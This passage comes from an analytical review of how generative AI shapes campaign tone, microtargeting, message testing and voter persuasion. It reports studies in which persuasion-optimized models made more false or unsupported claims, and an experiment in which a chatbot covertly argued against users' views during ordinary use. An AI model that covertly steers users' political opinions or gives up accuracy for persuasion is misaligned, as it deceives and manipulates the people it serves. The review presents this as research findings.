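In the worked model, a campaign's best tone does not depend on what its rival does. That is unrealistic if attacks work by undoing the rival's promotion, because an attack then achieves more against a rival who promotes heavily. Soubeyran allows for this and finds that when one side attacks more, the other can respond with more attacks or fewer, depending on the circumstances.

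The adjustments may be small, though. In his main example, the campaigns have equal budgets and both sensitivities are set at 0.5. If the rival devotes half its budget to attacks, the best reply is to do the same. If the rival devotes 20% or 80%, the best reply is to devote about 53% or 52%, respectively. A campaign in this example would therefore lose very little by ignoring its rival's tone. In the model by Li and colleagues, by contrast, a rival's attack could lead a purely positive campaign to attack back.

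Unequal budgets matter more because they can keep equal tools from canceling out. In the worked model, suppose A has a budget of 4 and B has a budget of 1. The best attack share is the same for both, but A gains twice as much as B. Without AI, A leads by 2.83 − 1.41 = 1.41. If both adopt the attack tool, A leads by 3.61 − 1.80 = 1.80. A's lead grows because the tool multiplies both campaigns' totals by the same factor.

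Unequal budgets can also lead only one campaign to adopt a tool. In this example the attack tool is worth 0.78 to A and 0.39 to B, so if it costs each of them 0.5, only A adopts it. Gueorguieva and colleagues found little sign of a cost barrier for AI text and images. A campaign at the 75th percentile of funding (about $238,000) scored only 4% higher on AI content than one at the 25th (about $20,000). Cheap subscriptions may explain the small gap. Large-scale testing and targeting could still favor campaigns with money and good voter data.

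In Soubeyran's model, unequal budgets also affect tone. With budgets of 4 and 1 and both sensitivities set at 0.5, the richer side spends 67% of its budget on attacks and the poorer side spends 33%. The richer side therefore has four times the money but spends eight times as much on attacks.

Both models hold total spending fixed, which leaves out the most obvious effect of generative AI, that it makes messages cheaper to produce. Suppose a voter used to receive ten messages, half of them attacks, and now receives a hundred in the same proportion. The voter sees fifty attacks instead of five, but tone, measured as the share of messages that are attacks, is still 50%.

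Additional messages eventually stop working, because voters have limited time and only some of them are open to persuasion. The square roots understate this limit, since they imply that a campaign sending a hundred times as many messages would gain ten times as much. Higher volume would push campaigns toward a more positive tone if voters tired of attacks sooner than of promotion, and toward a more negative tone if they tired of promotion first.

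The worked model also covers only one election, although repeated campaigns might change opinion itself. *Polarization by Design* (2025) finds that, over the longer term, competition between two elites adds a force that can work against polarization.

### Hiding attacks from voters who would punish them

Targeting can raise α without making an attack more persuasive. Suppose an attack sent to everyone gains 2 units among receptive voters and loses 1 unit through backlash, so α is 1. If the campaign can avoid half the people who would object, the backlash falls to 0.5 and α rises to 1.5. With β still at 1, the best attack share rises from 50% to 69%. If the campaign could avoid everyone who would object, the best share would be 80%.

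López Ortega (2022), in *Are microtargeted campaign messages more negative and diverse?*, tested whether campaigns attack more in microtargeted ads. He expected them to, because opponents, their supporters and journalists would be less likely to see the ads. An earlier study he cites, of the 2004 and 2008 US presidential campaigns, found more attacks in ads that ran only online than in television ads.

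His own data were 4,091 Facebook ads from national elections in Germany, Austria, Italy and Sweden in 2017 and 2018. Volunteers collected them with a browser plug-in, which also recorded how each advertiser had chosen its audience. Software compared the number of positive and negative words in each ad. The targeted ads were slightly more positive than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

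This is evidence against a large effect in those campaigns, but the test was weak. An ad counted as microtargeted if the advertiser had used even one criterion, such as age or region, which would do little to hide an attack. Counting words also measures mood more than criticism of an opponent. All four countries have several parties, which tends to discourage attacks of any kind.

Targeting may also have improved positive messages by just as much. A campaign can promise better pensions to retirees and cheaper childcare to parents, so that each group sees the promise more relevant to it. In the worked model, β then rises along with α, and the best tone need not change. López Ortega found that targeted ads covered slightly more topics, which suggests that campaigns used targeting partly to vary their subject matter.

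Campaigns also make targeting mistakes because they usually have to guess a person's politics from other data. An attack that reaches the wrong voter causes the backlash that targeting was meant to avoid. Better prediction would reduce these errors, so AI could make hidden attacks more attractive to campaigns even if it wrote no better than a human.

### Telling each voter about the issues that matter to them

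Microtargeting can also raise α by bringing up issues that a voter would otherwise have ignored. *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning* (Schipper and Woo, 2019) models an election in which voters are uncertain about the candidates' positions and unaware of some issues altogether. Candidates choose which issues to mention and to whom. They may be vague or silent about their positions, but may not lie. Each voter supports whichever candidate seems closer on the issues that came up.

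If both candidates can microtarget, the result is the same as if every voter knew every issue and every position. *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025) explains that this happens because, for any given voter, exactly one of the two candidates benefits from revealing their platform.

A voter may like candidate A's tax plan and never have thought about a landfill that A wants to build nearby. A has no reason to mention the landfill, and the voter has no reason to find A's silence suspicious. But A's rival, B, gains by telling this voter about it. If another voter would welcome the jobs the landfill would bring, A gains by telling that voter. Together, the candidates inform everyone whose vote the landfill would change.

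This is why Schipper and Woo call competition paramount for making voters aware of issues. Competition isn't needed when voters know the issue and are unsure only of a candidate's position, because they can draw conclusions from vagueness. Candidates with the most popular position will state it clearly. Voters then suspect everyone who stays vague, so candidates with the next most popular position state theirs too, and so on until only the least popular position remains unstated. Economists call this process unraveling.

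The result can fail without microtargeting. If B had to raise the landfill with the whole electorate, B might lose more votes among people who want the jobs than B gained among the neighbors, and so might say nothing. The result can also fail if voters don't work out what a candidate's silence or vagueness implies.

In that last case, negative campaigning helps because B can tell voters A's position directly instead of hoping they will see through A's vagueness. According to Schipper and Woo, allowing this restores the result for voters with limited political reasoning. A public message is enough in presidential elections, but parliamentary elections still require microtargeting.

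In this theory, campaigns therefore have a reason to attack even without anger or insults, because the most useful fact for a particular voter may be about the other candidate. Targeting raises α for voters who would respond more to a fact about the opponent, and β for those who would respond more to a fact about the sponsor. The theory does not imply that the first group is larger.

Rival AI tools also cancel out in a different sense here. Equal tools produce a tie in the worked model, but in this case they produce the result that fully informed voters would have chosen, which could be a landslide. The tools cancel only the advantage a candidate could have gained from voters' ignorance.

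### An advantage that lasts until the rival can target too

*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) shows how large an advantage one-sided targeting can give. In the paper, a challenger runs against a known status quo at 0 on a line from −1 to 1. The challenger knows where on the line his policy would end up, but voters do not, and they initially consider every point equally likely. He needs the support of both left voters, whose ideal point is −0.2, and right voters, whose ideal point is 0.4.

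The challenger cannot win with public advertising, because any information that makes left voters prefer him to the status quo makes right voters prefer the status quo, and vice versa.

Private messages let the candidate tell each group something different and true. When his policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, he tells the left voters exactly that. Policies between −0.4 and 0 are better for them than the status quo and policies above 0 are worse, but on average the range is just good enough for them to accept. He tells the right voters that his policy lies between −0.4 and 0.8, which is just good enough for them. Both groups vote for him. The range from −0.4 to 0.2 covers 30% of the line, so targeting raises his chance of winning from 0% to 30%.

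In almost every case where he wins, one group has made a mistake, because it would have been better off with the status quo. That group is the left voters if his policy is 0.1 and the right voters if it is −0.3. The strategy works even better when voters are further apart. If the right voters' ideal point is 0.5 instead of 0.4, his chance of winning rises to 34%.

The incumbent could ruin this plan with targeted attacks. If the challenger's policy is 0.1, the incumbent needs to prove this only to the left voters, and if it is −0.3, only to the right voters. The incumbent can do this without seeing the challenger's private messages, as long as it knows the challenger's real position and which voters would dislike it.

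Titova concludes that targeted advertising gives no advantage if both candidates can use it to reveal their own or their opponent's policies. Voters then choose as they would with complete information. She takes this result from Schipper and Woo and from a paper by Janssen and Teteryatnikova rather than deriving it in her own model. The challenger would still benefit from targeting if the incumbent only advertised his own policy publicly and the challenger had time to react.

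She proposes publishing all campaign ads, which would work even if only one side could target. In the example, voters on the right who saw the message meant for the left would learn that the policy could be no higher than 0.2 and would reject it. An archive of ads would be less effective against chatbots, since each private conversation can be different.

All of these results depend on candidates being at least minimally honest. In Titova's model, candidates can lie by omission but cannot state falsehoods. In *Mystifying but Not Misleading*, Janssen and Teteryatnikova (2016) identify two features of political culture that determine whether voters can still choose correctly when politicians are vague: whether statements contain a grain of truth, and whether politicians make comparative statements. Accurate attacks and contrast messages have a useful role because of the second feature.

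In Titova's model, targeted messages that voters cannot verify don't help a challenger win an otherwise unwinnable election, because voters discount them. Real voters may be more trusting. If they believe a false message and distrust the rival's correction, the rival can't undo the damage by using the same AI tools.

Competition also does not undo targeting that works through turnout. In Eldar and Hidir's model, political content makes people reflect on their preferences, and they vote only if they prefer one candidate strongly enough to outweigh the burden of voting. Campaigns choose who receives the content. If small burdens are more common than large ones, as a study they cite suggests, each campaign does best by targeting people who lean toward its rival.

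If a voter leans toward A by 80 to 20 and most people have low voting costs, one of Eldar and Hidir's examples implies a 93.6% chance that the voter turns out for A. Content that prompts reflection will probably confirm the preference, but that raises the chance only to 95.2%, because this voter was already almost certain to vote. If the content raises doubts instead, the chance falls to 83.8%. The average, weighted by likelihood, is 92.9%, so B gains slightly by sending the content, while A would lose by sending it.

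Eldar and Hidir present this as an explanation of negative campaigning, but strictly it explains whom a campaign targets, not its tone, because the content need not criticize anyone. The incentive remains when both campaigns act on it. If each has 500 supporters like the voter in the example and sends one such message to the other's supporters, expected turnout falls from 936 to 929 and the expected margin stays at zero. But the same kind of targeting can raise turnout among voters close to the middle, because people with no clear preference may discover one.

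## What tone a message optimizer selects

The worked model of tone assumes that each campaign knows how well its attacks and its positive messages work. Real campaigns don't know this, but they don't need to in order to use message-testing software. The software compares the scores of many messages and keeps the highest-scoring ones, whatever their tone. It selects attacks over positive messages only if the attacks score better on the measure the campaign has chosen.

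A campaign that tests its ads can end up choosing an attack even if attacks are no better on average. Suppose it drafts ten positive ads, each of which would win 10 votes per 10,000 viewers, and ten attack ads, of which five would each win 5 votes and five would each win 15. The averages are equal, but if the campaign tests all twenty accurately, it will air one of the five stronger attacks. In Desposato's model, a candidate who is far ahead avoids attacks because their effects are hard to predict. Testing weakens that reason because the campaign can discard the attacks that fail.

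If attacks and other messages have the same average effect and the same spread of effects, the optimizer will choose attacks about as often as they appear among the drafts. The people or models that write the drafts then determine the campaign's tone.

The usual substitutes for votes are survey answers, clicks and donations, and each of these may favor different messages.

### Does tone predict which ads win votes?

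Surveys that ask people how they will vote come closest to measuring votes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign, most of them attacks on Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. They ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans between March and Election Day. Each experiment randomly assigned people to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked them about the candidates. On average, an ad moved vote intention 0.7 percentage points in the direction its sponsor wanted, an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero.

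Coppock and colleagues conclude that attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones. The estimated difference in candidate ratings was close to zero. The estimate for vote intention is less precise, with attack ads doing 2.8 points better and a margin of error of about 3.1 points. That result is consistent with no difference, but also with an advantage several times as large as the ads' average effect.

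*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a larger archive of tests that the campaigns themselves had paid for. In 2018 and 2020, 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns used the survey platform Swayable to test 617 video ads on about 500,000 people. The researchers had access to every such test, so campaigns could not withhold the ads that tested badly. The table shows the average effect of an ad on vote choice and the standard deviation of the ads' true effects, which measures how much those effects varied from ad to ad.

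| Races | Average effect (points) | Spread of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The spread was about half the average effect, so ads were commonly 50% more effective than average, or 50% less. (The 2018 spread is the corrected figure from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.)

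Tone did not reliably predict which ads had larger effects. Research assistants coded each ad for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features. Features that went with larger effects in one set of races generally did not in another. The one exception was that pushier ads improved candidate ratings more in both sets of 2020 races, but this pattern did not hold for vote choice. According to the errata, the main features together accounted for 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice in the lower-level races of 2020 and none of it in the presidential race.

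A campaign therefore could not have used the results from 2018 to choose its tone in 2020. The archive also has no Republican ads, so researchers cannot use it to test whether attacks work equally well for both parties.

The opponent's messages may be one reason the best ad changes. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, for example, that the value of advertising a candidate's experience could depend on whether the opponent has just attacked it. A test during a live campaign measures how a message works on people who have already heard the other side, so a campaign that keeps testing is in effect searching for the best reply to its rival's current messages. If both campaigns do this, each one's results could go out of date when the other changes its messages. This may happen slowly, since Coppock and colleagues found that the same ad worked about equally well whenever they tested it in 2016.

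### What testing is worth

Tests also pick some winners by luck. If the ads' true effects and the test errors both follow bell curves, a simple formula gives the share of an ad's measured lead over the average ad that is real:

real share = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of true effects and e is the typical error of the test. If the error is 1 point, about 66% of a measured lead would be real with the 2018 spread of 1.4 points, but only about 8% with the 2020 presidential spread of 0.3 points. A campaign can reduce the error by paying for more respondents.

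Hewitt and colleagues simulated how much a typical Senate campaign should spend on testing. They assumed that an ad costs $15,000 to produce, that each survey respondent costs $2.50, and that untested advertising wins one vote per $200. Spending about 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing was best. In the simulation, this gained 1,581 votes for a campaign with $1 million and 15,197 for one with $5 million.

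These gains are 32% and 61% of what the same budgets would win without testing. In the worked model, equal tools raised both campaigns' totals by the same percentage. Testing helps the richer campaign more because that campaign can afford to run more tests and then show the best ad to more people.

The simulation assumes that differences between ads shrink in proportion when the ads are shown to the public instead of survey participants, which nobody appears to have checked. The researchers estimate that effects outside the survey are about a hundredth as large. If the effects of some ads fade faster than others, a test that measures opinion immediately could lead a campaign to choose an ad that has little effect by Election Day.

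Generative AI could bring the $15,000 close to zero for some kinds of ad, but it doesn't reduce the $2.50. A campaign with hundreds of variants would then spend most of its testing budget on respondents, so the campaign has a strong incentive to replace respondents with software.

### Training a model to win simulated elections

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated voters to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write campaign messages. Each model received the biographies of real congressional candidates and wrote two versions of a short speech for each candidate, with instructions to stay faithful to the biography. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 voters with different personalities, who explained their thoughts and chose between the two versions.

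The researchers trained the model using two methods. The simpler one trained it to imitate the speeches that most of these voters preferred, and the other also trained it to predict the voters' thoughts. The researchers used 1,024 candidates for training and a different 1,024 for testing. A training run took one to two hours on one graphics processor, which almost any campaign could afford.

The trained models then competed against their untrained originals. Software also checked the speeches for populist language and for what El and Zou call disinformation, meaning numbers that did not appear in the biography.

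| Model and training | Wins against untrained original | Speeches with populist language | Speeches with unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen, choices | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, choices and thoughts | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama, choices | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, choices and thoughts | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

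The paper's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share, 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The vote share gain comes from Llama, while the other two figures come from Qwen and are relative increases. For example, the 22.3% figure means that the share of Qwen's speeches containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.0%.

Neither the populism check nor the disinformation check measured attacks. The populism check flagged charged phrases such as "fight for the people," which can appear in a positive speech. The disinformation check counted any number missing from the biography, even a true one. One example did shift toward criticism after training. The untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution," while the trained versions had him opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. But the two speeches in each training pair promoted the same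 candidate, so there was no rival whose support an attack could reduce.

The experiment also suggests that when both sides train their models, most of the advantage from training disappears but the shift toward populist language remains. The better of the two trained Llama models scored 4.9 points above an even split against its untrained original, but only 1.6 points above against the other trained model. Both trained models used more populist language than the original.

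The simulated voters are the weakest part of the study. Their personalities came from a collection of character sketches that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language still rose, by an average of 19%, but the average change in unsupported numbers was zero, so the result for populism is more robust than the one for disinformation.

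El and Zou tested their method on real people only for product descriptions, where 56% of choices favored the trained model's version. This result makes it plausible that the method would also win over some real voters, but voters have party loyalties and already know something about politics. El and Zou note that real people might penalize fabricated information, which would weaken the incentive to produce it.

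### Dense claims instead of insults

A different kind of message does best when real people are the judges. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to argue for a position using one of eight strategies, chosen at random, and compared people's opinions afterward with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

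Providing facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The well-known techniques of moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (listening without judgment and exchanging personal stories) did worse than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than 1 point.

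The researchers also built a message optimizer. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive. It also added about one checkable claim per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

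Accuracy fell much further in some other cases. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

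The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its arguments became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test of whether lying helps, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. The researchers also found no sign that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

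An optimizer built to persuade may therefore favor messages full of claims, some of them false, over insults. Such a message is still an attack if it mainly criticizes the opponent. The experiments were about issues, so they do not show whether facts about a rival persuade people more than facts about the sponsor.

The loss of accuracy weakens the more hopeful theories of microtargeting. In Schipper and Woo's model, competition leads to the result that fully informed voters would choose, but only if candidates do not lie. A campaign could break that condition unintentionally by choosing the most persuasive chatbot.

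These results may differ from El and Zou's because of the format as well as the audience. A one-paragraph speech has little room for evidence, while the British conversations lasted nine minutes on average. An optimizer might therefore select slogans for short ads and dense argument for chatbots.

### Clicks and donations

Clicks measure attention, whether or not it helps the sponsor. An angry opponent who clicks on an attack counts as much as an undecided voter who wants to learn more. Click counts also omit backlash. If attacks draw more clicks than messages promoting the candidate, a campaign that maximizes clicks could become more negative while losing votes.

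There is little evidence on what tone a message optimizer selects. In one version of their experiment, El and Zou showed simulated users two posts about the same news story, and the users chose one to "like." After training on the users' choices and thoughts, the share of posts with unsupported numbers rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. El and Zou did not measure whether the posts became more critical of anyone, and simulated likes are at best a rough guide to real clicks.

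Donations are a more precise score, because a campaign knows exactly how much each appeal raised. But most donors already support the candidate, so their response gives little information about how anyone else would react. An attack that works very well as a fundraising email might drive away undecided voters if the campaign also uses it in television ads.

Even an optimizer that seeks donations won't necessarily select attack ads. *Emotional Campaigning in Politics* finds that both heartwarming ads and attack ads can motivate people to support a candidate through the emotions they arouse, depending on whether the ad matches the viewer's party. The study measured motivation rather than donations, so it doesn't show which tone would raise the most money.

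### Testing messages on simulated voters

Axios describes two of the products that Republican campaigns used to simulate voters in the 2026 midterms. Aaru creates AI agents meant to resemble an area's voters, which a campaign can poll or use to test ads. MiroFish lets staff load polls and news stories and ask how an event, such as the end of the Iran war, might change what voters do. Republicans who had used Aaru said it represented local electorates well and was much faster and cheaper than polling. These are customers' impressions, and a campaign cannot tell from a plausible answer whether real voters would agree with it.

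In Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, thinks parties can rely on simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, where a mistake has minor consequences. He advises against using them to learn how people make sense of politics, or to make a major decision such as whether to join an alliance.

Novelli's advice also depends on how a campaign creates its simulated voters. The least reliable method is to ask an ordinary chatbot to invent a person. The most accurate may be a "digital twin," a copy of a real individual, but this raises legal problems and needs a lot of computing power. He prefers a middle course, in which the simulated population matches the real one statistically without copying any individual.

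Novelli says that language models imitate average behavior well but are poor at reproducing outliers, who can influence other people's opinions. This could distort a campaign's choice of tone. If most supporters enjoy an attack but a few find it disgusting, a simulator that produces mostly average supporters will underestimate the backlash.

A persuasion test that has people read a message and then asks about an issue would not measure whether the message lowered their trust in the organization that sent it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge different kinds of campaign contact. People trusted the organization less when the contact was openly persuasive and when it came from a chatbot instead of a human.

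Simulated answers can also be wrong about basic patterns of opinion. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion article for the trade publication Campaigns & Elections, Allen Porter describes a study that compared simulated answers with a major survey of American voters. Of the statistical relationships estimated from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and nearly a third of these pointed in the opposite direction. The results also changed when the researchers reworded their prompts or the developer updated the model.

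Porter also cites the Pew Research Center's concern that AI has more trouble representing Republican views than Democratic ones and understates how much people disagree. If so, Republican campaigns may have adopted a tool that is less accurate about their own supporters than about Democrats. A study in Chile, however, found excellent results on some questions about trust, although accuracy varied widely between questions and groups.

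A larger sample of human respondents reduces the random part of e, the error in the formula for the real share of an ad's lead. But polling a million more simulated voters leaves the error unchanged, because they all come from the same flawed model. Testing more variants then makes the winner more likely to be a message the simulator overrates.

Suppose a positive message gains 3 votes per 1,000 viewers and an attack gains 2, but a simulator predicts that the attack will gain 4. A campaign that relies on the simulator will attack. If its rival tests messages on real people and stays positive, the campaign falls behind by 1 vote per 1,000 viewers and may eventually discover the mistake. If both campaigns use simulators with the same error, both attack and their gains cancel out, so the election result gives them no reason to doubt their simulators. Two simulators built on similar language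 models could easily share such an error.

Another risk is that simulated opinion will influence real opinion. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a Syracuse University professor who has studied campaign technology since 1996, told Karpas that politicians might learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and then repeat it back to the public. If voters took their cues from those politicians, a simulator's mistaken prediction could partly come true.

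The text bots that NPR describes give campaigns feedback from real people, but few of the voters who received such texts in Wisconsin replied, and those who did may have been unrepresentative. Campaigns could get a more reliable check by using the simulator to narrow down the variants, then testing the finalists on a random sample of voters. Testing five finalists on 2,000 people each would cost $25,000 at $2.50 per person.

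## How far AI messages persuade, and what remains when both sides use them

A message that does well in a survey test may still win few votes. Long before campaigns had generative AI, researchers measured how much campaign contact changes votes in real elections, and their results provide a baseline for judging AI tools.

### Campaign contact before AI

In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare them with voters it left alone. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such studies of American campaigns' mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine of their own. Contact during the last two months before a general election had, on average, about zero effect on which candidate voters chose. Their best guess from the earlier studies was that it persuaded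 1 voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate they thought defensible was 1 in 175.

The new studies used a national canvassing group, whose staff asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 percentage points. In Ohio, around the start of September 2016, they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by roughly 6 points. That gain had disappeared by Election Day, and the same canvass had no detectable effect on the Senate race in the final weeks. The television ads that briefly helped Rick Perry in Texas in 2006 also did not help when the campaign ran them closer to the election.

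Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the end of a general election campaign, voters know each candidate's party and have already heard the arguments they care about. Persuasion is easier without party labels. Contact moved votes on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 points.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Chatbots have had larger effects than these, though the effects were measured in surveys. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and each then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. The conversations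 had only three rounds of messages (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

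A change in preference affects an election only if it changes someone's vote. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AFP that about one in 25 respondents in the United States, and roughly one in 10 in Canada and Poland, switched the candidate they said they would vote for. He added that intentions are not the same as votes (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, where the effect reached double digits. The effects were smallest in an American presidential race and larger where voters had no party label to guide them, as in the field experiments. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Chatbots may persuade better than canvassers, but party loyalty limits the effects of both, and those effects fade with time.

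### AI against skilled human persuaders

Comparing a chatbot with an ad doesn't show whether AI is more persuasive or conversation is a stronger medium. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in the same medium. British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI, without being told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

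The human persuaders ranged from ordinary participants to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for everyone except the ordinary participants. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
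|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practiced against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

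Much of AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. A campaign whose chatbot sends short text messages could therefore lose much of the advantage AI showed in these experiments.

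AI could also change what people did. In another experiment, an AI model and canvassers from a British fundraising firm each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Even a small lasting effect is rare in persuasion research, but a campaign that talked to voters in spring could not count on much of the effect remaining in November.

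### From a paid conversation to an ordinary one

All the AI experiments described so far paid people to pay attention. A campaign has to find voters who will listen, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most research on AI persuasion skips this step. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use an older theory that divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Adding the time until the election gives a rough formula:

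votes changed = people contacted × share who engage × share of those who switch × share of switches that last

A large texting campaign can change few votes when few people reply, few of those switch, and most switches fade. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, an AI operation texted about 1.1 million voters, and around 10,000 replied. If each reply had led to a conversation as persuasive as those in the American presidential experiment, one person in 25, or 400 people, would have switched. If a third of those switches had lasted a month, about 133 people would still have held their new choice on Election Day, or one for every 8,300 voters texted.

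The true figure could be higher. Wisconsin's judicial elections have no party labels on the ballot, so the rate of one in 10 from Canada and Poland might be more realistic, which would mean about 330 voters. The figure could also be lower, because someone who texts back a few words has not had a conversation. Even 133 votes could be worth the money if the texts are cheap enough, but that is far fewer than a reader might expect from a laboratory effect of several points.

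Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use with a single openly persuasive conversation. They built a general-purpose chatbot with standard features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the first group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

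Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a ballot proposal for a monthly payment of $1,500, covert persuasion would have moved support by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21. With its margin of error, the smaller estimate ranges from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert effect on such a vote could have been zero.

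There were few opportunities to persuade. The researchers chose a subject connected to everyday topics such as jobs and money, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, 40% of the group never encountered it.

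Limited exposure explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who had received at least one covert argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Some people had more than twice as many of these conversations as others but did not move further. One likely reason for the weaker effect is that the covert arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect may also have faded over time. Among people whose conversations gave an opening to raise the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was twice as large, at 0.14, although this comparison was not randomized.

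A company that controls a popular chatbot could try covert persuasion of this kind, but a campaign would more likely use an openly political bot, which would deliver a stronger message to fewer people. Waiting for voters to ask a chatbot about politics wouldn't reach many people either. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for the last week of September 2026, just before the midterms. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

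Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion technology, its effects should be visible outside studies, and that there is no evidence of them. This lack of evidence counts against very large effects, but only weakly against modest ones. Few campaigns had used persuasive chatbots by late 2026, and if two rivals used them equally well, the election result might look the same as if neither had.

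### Tailoring the message and choosing the audience

Personalization could in theory offset some of these losses, but only if different people respond to different arguments. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that earlier research disputed this assumption, although they say most scholars accept that microtargeting persuades.

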